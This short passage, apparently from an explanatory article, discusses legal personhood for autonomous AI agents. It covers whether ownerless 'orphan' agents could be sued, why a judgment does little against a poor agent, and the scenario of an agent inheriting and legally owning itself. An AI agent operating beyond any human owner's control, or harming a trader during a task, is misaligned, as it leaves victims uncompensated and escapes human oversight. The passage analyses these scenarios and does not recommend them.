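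Legal personhood would make the most difference for an orphan with plenty of money, because its victims could sue it and be paid. It would help less against an agent with little money, since the trader could win a judgment against the price-selling agent, collect its $2 and still be owed $4,998. Hu and Fangting add that an agent with legal personhood could be taxed and bankrupted but might also inherit, so it could end up legally owning itself. Agents with willing owners don't need personhood, because ordinary law already offers companies and foundations, such as the one that signs contracts for Truth Terminal.
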